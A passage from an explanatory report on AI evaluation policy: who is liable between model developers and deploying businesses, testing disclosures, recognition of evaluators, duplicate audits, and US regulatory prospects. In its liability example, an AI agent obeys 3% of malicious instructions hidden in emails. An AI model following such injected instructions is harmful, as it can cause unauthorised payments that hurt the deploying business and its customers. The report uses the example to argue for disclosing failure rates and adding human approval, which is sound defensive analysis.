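The travel agency has an equally good excuse, because it can't inspect the model and may not hear when the developer changes it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that developers hold most of the privileged information about AI systems, while businesses across the economy deploy tools they didn't build. It adds that emerging evaluation standards mostly cover the model's behaviour and neglect the wider system.

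The fairest division of responsibility would follow what each company controls and knows. If the agent obeys 3% of malicious instructions in emails during the developer's tests, and the travel agency receives 1,000 such emails a year, the agency should expect about 30 successful attacks. Once the developer discloses this rate, the agency is responsible for limiting the damage, for example by requiring a person to approve payments. If the developer hides the rate, or an update raises it to 9% and the developer doesn't tell the agency, the developer should be responsible for the extra harm.

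Large developers write the contracts, so they can bury a 3% failure rate in a long document and make a small travel agency accept all the risk. A joint position can't rewrite contract law in ten countries, but it could define a short test summary that developers give to deployers, including the scaffold used in testing, the known failure rates and the changes that would require a new test. Deployers would then run a smaller test with their own tools and permissions. A travel agency with four employees could buy that test from its software supplier.

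### Disputes that may come next

The following predictions are inferences from current proposals.

The first new disagreement may be over which evaluators to recognise. Amodei would let government agencies license outside organisations to carry out mandatory tests. If Congress adopted that, a developer might ask whether a test by the British or Singaporean institute satisfied American law. An evaluator licensed in only one country would have an interest in arguing that it did not, so evaluators could obstruct mutual recognition even where developers and regulators both wanted it.

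Duplicate testing will probably become a bigger complaint as well. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), and lawmakers are still learning what auditing involves. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California applies its own law to have effects around the world. If states and countries write their audit rules before the Network finishes its guidance on agents, developers may have to satisfy several incompatible sets of rules.

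Federal AI regulation in the United States is hard to predict. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto any regulation, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate. Until it is clear whether a law will pass, American developers can call for one without having to comply with it, and their support for specific requirements remains untested.
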